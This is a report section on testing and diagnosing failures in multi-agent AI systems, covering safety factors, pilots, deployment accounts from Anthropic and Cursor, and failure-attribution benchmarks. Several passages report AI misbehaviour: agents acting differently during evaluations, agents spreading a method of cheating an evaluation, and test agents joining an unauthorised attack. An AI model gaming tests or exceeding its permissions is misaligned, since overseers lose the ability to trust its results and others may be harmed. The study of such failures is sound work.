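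Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor to allow for the differences between simulation and real use. The company multiplies the failure rate it saw in simulation by this factor, which should be larger if the company has less reason to trust the simulation. Reid and colleagues give no values for the factor and no measurements from which to choose one. If the simulated failure rate is 0.5%, a factor of 2 gives 1% and a factor of 10 gives 5%. The company might accept 1% and reject 5%, so its decision could rest on a guess.

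The method is least useful for rare failures. If the simulation produces none, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. Starting from the highest plausible failure rate avoids this problem. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, that rate is about 1%, so a factor of 3 would give an estimate of 3%. However, the factor would still be a guess.

A company could estimate a factor from its own pilot. If a failure occurs on 0.5% of orders in the sandbox and 2% in the pilot, the factor for that failure is 4. The factor may be quite different for other failures. For example, a simulation might reproduce fairly well how agents pass on a false number, but much less well how they compete for resources over several months.

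Pilots can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that during a pilot the agents make a serious mistake on 2% of orders, and managers who check every order catch 90% of the mistakes. Then only 0.2% of orders go wrong. If the managers check just one order in ten after deployment, about 1.8% will go wrong, about nine times as many, although the agents haven't changed. The company should therefore count the agents' mistakes before managers correct them.

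Even this count can miss coordination problems. A manager who explains an unclear request may prevent a misunderstanding between agents, leaving no mistake to record. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that close human involvement can hide them this way. Reducing supervision in steps, and checking the failure rate after each one, would help reveal these problems.

Some models also behave differently during tests. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries warn that agents may change their behaviour to get good results during evaluations. If an agent is more careful in a sandbox than in real use, extra sandbox runs will only give a more precise estimate of its error rate in the sandbox. Running the same cases in both the sandbox and the pilot could expose the difference, unless the pilot also looks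 like a test.

Official guidance from 2026 recommends a similar sequence. IMDA advises organisations to test agents individually and together, repeat the tests under realistic conditions, then deploy the system gradually and keep monitoring it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The most direct way to judge staged testing would be to compare its results with failures after deployment. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues followed a system from testing into use. Reid and colleagues illustrate their method with invented cases. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison for a multi-agent system.

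Comparing test results fairly with failures in deployment would be difficult. Companies fix the faults their tests reveal, so many of the failures a good test predicts never occur. Systems that do very badly may never be deployed, which leaves researchers with only the ones that passed.

Researchers could avoid both problems by running systems on real cases before repairing them, while staff do the actual work. The agents would receive the same information as the staff but have no power to act. The researchers would first write down the failure rates they expected from the earlier tests, then compare them with the agents' actual failure rates. With enough systems, they could learn whether the tests identify the least reliable ones, and how large a safety factor each kind of failure needs. But because the agents couldn't act, failures that build up through their own actions would still appear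 only in a pilot or in full deployment.

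## What has been learned from systems in use

Some failures that tests miss should show up once systems are in real use. The most detailed public accounts of such systems come from Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Both companies sell agents, and their staff wrote the accounts.

### A research system

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a product that researches questions on the web and in users' files. A lead agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to subagents that search at the same time, and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed after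 a slow, step-by-step search.

Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind the 90.2% gain, which could be a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The group also used more computation. Compared with a chat, Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the gain therefore probably came from extra searching, which a single agent might partly match if it could use more tokens.

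Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system divided work badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. This was a coordination problem rather than a cascade, a shared error or conformity. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

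Another fault looks more like a shared error. Human testers noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms (websites written to rank highly in search results) over better sources such as academic papers. Extra subagents with the same preference would only have found more bad sources. Anthropic updated the agents' instructions with advice on judging sources, and this helped. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the preference came from the model or from the search engine's ranking.

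Anthropic also reports that errors compound over long runs, because one failed step can send agents in an entirely different direction. Its engineers built the system to resume from saved checkpoints, retry failed operations and tell agents when a tool is broken. These compounding errors are the closest thing to a cascade in the account, which doesn't report how often one agent's error misled another.

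### Two coding projects

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger job from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

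The 16 agents had no orchestrator. Each picked its own next task and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it broke, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. This let agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

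Sixteen copies of one model got stuck on the same bug because the kernel couldn't compile until someone fixed it. The agents had no shared inability to fix the bug, and agents on different models would have met it too, so this wasn't monoculture collapse. A problem closer to a cascade arose late in the project, when new features often broke working parts of the agents' shared code. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but new work continued to break old features as the compiler neared the limits of what the model could do.

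Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an attempt at Cursor to have hundreds of agents build a web browser. At first the agents were equals and recorded their tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them did only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

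Lin then separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems. The original problems show that giving agents equal status doesn't make them divide work well. They weren't examples of conformity, since no agent had given up its own answer.

*Towards self-driving codebases*, a fuller account by Lin a month later, describes how Cursor added an agent to check and merge everyone's work. Lin removed it because hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it. Experiments with three or four agents would be unlikely to reveal this delay.

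Lin also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in one another's way. With some errors allowed, the system reached about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin reports that the error rate was small and constant, but doesn't publish the figure. We would expect a constant rate if agents corrected errors as fast as they introduced them.

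The clearest cascade in the project began with its instructions. Nobody could extend the first browser's design into a full browser, and Lin blames the initial specification for this. Hundreds of workers could each complete their tasks and still be adding to a design that the project had to replace. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained parts.

### Behaviour that spread

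The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems in mathematics. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation, and the method spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. The spread through the library resembles a cascade, while the reluctant agents' decision to cheat is closer to conformity. Other agents later challenged the cheating without human intervention. Agents also had a channel for reporting problems, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

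In July 2026, over 90% of the 533 OpenAI test agents then active on a shared message board quickly joined an unauthorised attack on another company, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude agents run a shop with real money, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent to oversee the shopkeeping agent. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried the shop in their newsroom for three weeks. They staged a boardroom coup against the CEO agent, and profits collapsed, according to the newspaper's story as carried by To Vima. The CEO agent may have failed for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different fix: it shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses, it trusted what the shopkeeper told it, or the journalists misled it directly.

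### A thin and selective record

We can't estimate from these accounts how often multi-agent systems fail. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, so there are few systems to report on. Companies also choose which ones to describe. None of the three main accounts compares a group with a single agent given the same number of tokens, or counts failures by cause. *Agents of Chaos* likewise finds "limited empirical grounding" for claims about which failures emerge when agents run continuously among people and other agents.

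First-hand accounts can also leave out important details. Lin's first account described the browser as built "from scratch", but the trade publication R&D World reported that the browser's code used Mozilla's Servo browser engine and an outside layout library. In the later account, Lin acknowledged that the agents had used some outside components and attributed this to an oversight in the instructions.

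Coding and web research are also unusually easy to check. Programs can be tested, and readers can follow links to sources. Agents that write marketing plans or judge complaints get much less feedback, so their errors may last longer and be less likely to be reported.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Monitoring can show that failures are rising, but to fix them, a team has to find the agent and step responsible for each one, which researchers call failure attribution. Cemri and colleagues' failure types describe only what went wrong in a run.

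*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for automatically identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems, each on a task with a correct answer that the agents failed to reach. The researchers looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

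Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. The best method for finding the agent named the right one 53.5% of the time, well above the average of about 21% for random guesses. A different method was best at finding the step, but it named the right one only 14.2% of the time, barely above the average of about 12% for random guesses. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

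The diagnoses were more useful when taken together. In the one system with enough failures to compare, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team could therefore use many unreliable diagnoses to decide which agent to repair first.

More recent methods do better. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps depended on which, then estimate how correcting each step would change the final answer. This raised average accuracy over the best earlier method by 12.5 percentage points on short logs and 4.0 on long ones. The paper's summary gives the gain as "up to" 8.27 points, but that is the average of the two. The method took about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for a simple prompt.

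Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models with simple prompts. The table shows how often each approach correctly identified the step responsible for the failure. Short logs have at most ten steps, and long ones have up to 130.

| Approach | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
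| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| DCFA, average of six models (Wang and colleagues) | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best result for naming the right step in long logs amounts to 11 correct answers. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. Better models have clearly helped, but even the best name the wrong step in most long logs.

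A model's internal activity may also contain information that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the failing step from this activity. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, unlike the prompted model, the classifiers had been trained on labelled failures.

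### Why there may be no single cause

Failures are hard to attribute partly because people disagree about which steps were faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would accept either order.

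In and colleagues argue that benchmarks that accept only one step as correct make models look worse than they are. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, then scored the models' rankings against that order, with 1 for a perfect match. On long logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random rankings scored 0.13. The models therefore found many of the steps that experts considered important, but their rankings were still far from matching the experts'.

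Researchers also define the cause of a failure differently. In the example of the misread sales chart, the cause under Zhang and colleagues' definition would be the forecasting agent, because it made the first mistake. Suppose the company had also used a checking agent, which missed the false figure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until it missed the error. The company may need to fix both agents.

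Wang and colleagues give an example of this kind of cascade. A web-searching agent returned an incomplete description of a programming language, the orchestrator passed it on without checking it, and a third agent invented an answer to fill the gap. DCFA identified the third agent's step as decisive because correcting it would have helped most. A team that read only this result would fix the invention but might not fix the incomplete search or add the missing check.

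### The logs a team would need

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset can't be reliably explained from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records and tested how often a model could identify the step that caused the failure. It was right 30% of the time with the full record, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when details of the system's design and settings were also removed. Accuracy rose to 33% when the model had the full record and could also re-run the system from a suspected step.

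Their records include the task, the system's code, and each agent's instructions and tools. For every step, the records also include the agent's full input, its output, and the details and results of any tool it used. This is a good basis for distinguishing cascading errors, shared blind spots and conformity, but a team would need further evidence.

| Failure | What the logs need to show | A re-run that would test it |
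|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Everything the receiving agent read, and where each claim came from | Replace the wrong message with a corrected one |
| Shared error | Each agent's model version, instructions and sources, and its answer before any contact with the others | Give each agent the original evidence alone, then try a different model |
| Conformity | The agent's own answer before it saw its peers' answers, and what it read before changing it | Ask it to reconsider without its peers' answers |

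Suppose the forecasting and production agents both report sales of 105,000 units when the true figure is 10,500. A log of their final outputs would look the same whether the failure was a cascade, a shared error or conformity. It is a cascade if the production agent read only the forecast, and a shared error if both agents misread the chart without seeing each other's work. It is conformity if the production agent first wrote 10,500 and changed its answer after reading the forecast.

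Conformity is the hardest of the three failures to establish, because a system that doesn't ask for an agent's answer before showing it its peers' answers has no record of whether the answer changed. Asking the agent afterwards is less reliable, because Weng and colleagues found that a model may not acknowledge its peers' influence.

Complete logs can also conflict with privacy. Cursor recorded every message, action and output with a timestamp so engineers could replay a run. Anthropic watches patterns in its agents' decisions and interactions without monitoring the contents of individual conversations. These patterns can show which agents exchanged messages, but not whether one adopted another's false claim. A company with confidential data could keep complete records for test cases and only patterns for all other runs.

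One re-run isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure, because agents don't always give the same answer to the same input. If an agent fails 60% of the time whatever message it receives, a single re-run with a corrected message will succeed by chance 40% of the time, and the original message will then wrongly look like the cause. The team should re-run the step many times with each version of the message and compare the failure rates.
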